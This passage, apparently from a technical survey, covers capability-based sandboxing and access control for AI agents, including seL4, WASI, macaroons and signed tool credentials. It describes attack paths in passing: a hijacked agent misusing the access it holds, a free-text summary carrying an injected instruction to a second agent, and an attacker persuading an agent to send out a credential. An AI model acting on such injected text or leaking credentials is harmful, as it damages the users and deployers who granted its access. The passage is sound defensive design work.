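Other projects apply capabilities in software that runs on an ordinary operating system. In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) describes a runtime for agents that write their own tools, start helper agents and save their state for later. A new tool changes what the agent can ask for but gives it no new access to existing resources. Restoring an old copy of saved state could bring back access that someone has since revoked, so the runtime gives the restored agent only the access that is in both the saved copy and the current grants. Agents completed all 33 tasks in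 the main evaluation, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals among 119 checks of each kind. Zhang doesn't claim that the runtime isolates programs as strongly as a kernel could.

seal's *Agent runtime* describes a system that puts the agent loop in a WebAssembly sandbox. The loop can act only through an interface that the host checks and records. So far the sandbox holds only the loop, which communicates with the model and chooses tools, while the rest of seal runs outside it.

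In August 2026 Cloudflare released a capability-based platform for company agents and applications, as InfoQ's *Cloudflare OS* (2026) reports. It is called an operating system but doesn't replace the kernel. An earlier internal version controlled access per tool server, which Cloudflare found wasn't enough once employees began using it to work together. Kenton Varda, the lead architect, previously founded Sandstorm, which let people run web applications on their own server and used a powerbox to connect them.

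### Software that expects ambient authority

The main obstacle to running an agent on these systems is existing software. Compilers, package managers and Git expect to open any file by name, look up users and contact servers. Even tcpdump could at first use capability mode only when the user had turned off the conversion of numeric internet addresses into names, which requires contacting a server. The University of Cambridge's *Capsicum* describes a helper service that looks up the names for tcpdump. Voss lists several FreeBSD programs that now use Capsicum, but most software doesn't.

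This matters more for agents than for many other programs because models have learned to work on ordinary Unix systems. In experiments by Davidovich and colleagues, agents did noticeably worse when the usual method stopped working. An unfamiliar operating system could cause the same problem on a larger scale.

WASI's standard library lets a program ask for a file by its ordinary path, then looks for a matching folder among those the host has passed in. The program keeps its familiar interface, and requests outside those folders fail. This works for many simple programs, but not for those that depend on Unix features WASI lacks.

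A capability-based system can run far more software in virtual machines than it can natively. UNSW researchers have booted a working Windows desktop in a virtual machine on seL4. Programs inside a virtual machine still have ambient authority, but a deployer could put the agent in one machine and the test runner in another, and use capabilities to control what passes between them. DornerWorks, a company that builds systems on seL4, starts with all of a satellite's old code in a virtual machine and moves applications out one at a time, so that the system works at every stage.

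An agent also starts and stops programs constantly, but developers usually fix the layout of an seL4 system in advance. Carrels, a UNSW project, aims to let containers be added and removed while the system runs, and reports low overhead in early tests.

Coding agents may also make it easier to adapt programs to use capabilities. The work is tedious, but it suits an agent because automatic tests can check much of the result. That would weaken one of the reasons Unix never adopted capabilities, although people would still have to review changes to the programs that protect the rest of the system.

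### Misuse of legitimate capabilities

Capabilities let the harness postpone part of the decision about which access a task needs, but the harness still has to make it. Deciding one step at a time could lead an agent to collect far more access than it needs. Xu tested this on 23,448 workflows built from Google's permission tables and found that choosing permissions step by step reached the minimum for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. The result may not hold for Microsoft's permissions because they are coarser.

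A hijacked agent can also misuse the capabilities it rightly holds. *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* gives the example of a word processor under an attacker's control, which may corrupt the documents it is editing but shouldn't be able to search the user's home folder for private keys. Narrow capabilities limit how many files the bug-fixing agent could damage this way, and revocation limits how long it has to do so.

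Capabilities that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. *AgenticOS* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, considers attacks that use such combinations as a separate class. Limits on data can stop some of these combinations, and the deployer can also split the work between agents. One agent could read strangers' messages and hold no other capabilities, while a second edits the code. The second agent is safer only if the first sends it only values, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list, that are too simple to contain an instruction. A free-text summary could carry the attack to the second agent.

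### Services outside the operating system

A kernel, like a local sandbox, can't control what the agent's account may do on a remote service. One solution is the go-between in the bug-fix example, which keeps the site's key and gives the agent only a capability to submit one change to one project. The harness can revoke that capability immediately, even if the site takes time to cancel a key.

A service could instead accept capabilities directly. It would have to rely on cryptography to prevent forgery, because there is no shared kernel to do so. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines such a capability as a signed record of the tool, the permitted inputs, the type of operation and the expiry time. If the agent alters the record, the service rejects it because the signature no longer matches.

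Macaroons, a kind of web credential, also allow attenuation. Anyone who holds one can add a restriction, such as "read only" or "this project only", without contacting the service, and later holders can't remove it. An agent could therefore give a helper a weaker credential, just as it gives its test runner weaker capabilities. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that each handover should also preserve a record of the chain from the person who authorised the work to the agent or worker that does it.

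A signed credential such as a macaroon is text, so an attacker can persuade an agent to send it out. A program on seL4 avoids this risk because it holds only a reference to an entry in its own capability list, which is useless to anyone else. The egress proxy's placeholders can keep a signed credential away from the agent, and a service can tie the credential to one agent's private key. A service can also revoke the credential before it expires, but only if it checks for revocation at every use.
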